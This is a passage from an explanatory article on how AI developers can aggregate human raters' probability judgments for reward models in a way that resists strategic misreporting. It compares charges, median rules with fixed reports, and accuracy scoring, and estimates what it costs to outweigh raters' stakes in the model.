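Exaggerating brings the result closer to what the rater wants, but the charge rises by more than the rater gains.

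The payments work without a panel or a later outcome, but whoever runs the scheme must be able to charge raters. Park and colleagues suggest that a government agency could tax raters or a company could use negative payments. A developer might deduct the charge from a fixed wage.

A harder requirement is that d measure, in money, how much each rater minds the result. If the tenth rater minds four times as much as d indicates, their best report is 1 again. d is likely to be too low for the raters who most want to steer the model. No one paid a charge in any of the paper's experiments, so how people would respond to one is unknown.

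### The median under two motives

Using the median makes charges unnecessary. Suppose five raters report 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and the developer uses the middle report, 0.4. The rater at 0.6 would like a higher result, but reporting 1 would leave the median at 0.4, and reporting less than 0.4 would lower it. Raters who want the result as close as possible to their own view therefore cannot do better than reporting honestly. A rater who wants the highest possible result will report 1, but this has no more effect than any other report above the median.

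The median helps protect against strategic raters, but it also discards information about how confident raters are. With an odd number of raters, the median is above 0.5 exactly when most of the reports are, so it always favours the same side as a majority vote. One of the main reasons to collect probabilities was to give extra influence to someone who is nearly certain when the others are close to 0.5, and the median can't do that.

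Adding fixed reports makes the median more sensitive to raters in the minority. Suppose six raters report 0.9 and four report 0.1. The average is 0.58, but the median is 0.9. If the developer adds nine fixed reports, at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, the median of all nineteen reports is 0.6. Honesty is still a best strategy for each rater, because the fixed reports have the same effect as additional raters whose reports never change.

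These results cover a single number. Combining whole probability distributions is harder when there are more than two outcomes, such as when the panel can declare a tie. *Level-strategyproof Belief Aggregation Mechanisms* (2021) proves that a rule must always follow a single expert if it satisfies the paper's version of strategyproofness and also, roughly, makes the group certain of whatever every expert is certain of.

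Hao and Duan accept that using the median gives people no reason to lie in games where they state their location and want a facility built nearby. But the raters in their 2024 paper each want the developer to select their own report, so they have a reason to copy each other, as described earlier. Among the five raters above, the one at 0.9 cannot be selected if they report honestly, but might be if they report about 0.4. So a developer who uses the median should not also give the rater in the middle a bonus, public credit or more work.

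### Can a score outweigh a stake in the model?

If raters aren't scored for accuracy, averaging their probabilities is safe from strategic reporting only when they don't want to influence the result. With binary votes, raters also have no reason to misreport when they want their preferred output to win each pair, as long as the developer decides each pair separately. The same is true of taking the median of their probabilities when each rater wants the resulting number to be close to their own view. None of these rules protects a trained reward model from a rater who plans across many pairs, so the developer may want to add a payment for accuracy.

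Raters weigh such a payment against their stake in the model. Suppose a perfect forecast of the panel's vote earns ten cents under the Brier rule and the worst possible forecast earns nothing. A rater wants the model to give short answers, and would give up one cent per pair to move their report from 0 to 1 in favour of the shorter response. By the earlier formula, they overstate the shorter response's probability by 0.05.

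Now suppose the form is binary, and a vote that matches the panel's earns ten cents. The same rater votes for the shorter response whenever they think the panel has more than a 0.45 chance of choosing it, instead of 0.5. If their beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shorter response's share of their votes rises by five percentage points. The average distortion is therefore almost the same as with probabilities, but it comes from a few close calls switching sides rather than from a slight shift in nearly every report. Once raters are scored, richer reports don't make a plain average easier to steer.

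The score in this example is affordable, since an honest rater whose probability is 0.7 on every pair would earn $790 over 10,000 pairs. One cent per pair comes to $100, probably more than most paid raters would give up to make a chatbot briefer. But a company that wants the model to recommend its product might value the same influence at $10,000. Keeping the distortion at 0.05 would then require a score range of $10 per pair, and the honest rater would earn $79,000.

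Hiring more raters doesn't reduce the bill. With 100 raters per pair instead of ten, each has a tenth of the influence, so a tenth of the score is enough, but the developer has to pay ten times as many people. Since the developer can't tell who has a large stake, everyone has to receive the score that a rater with a large stake would need.

Simulations can help a developer look for profitable lies before raters find them, but failing to find any is weak evidence that none exist. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) warn that auctions designed by neural networks can appear truthful in training only because the search for profitable false bids was too weak.
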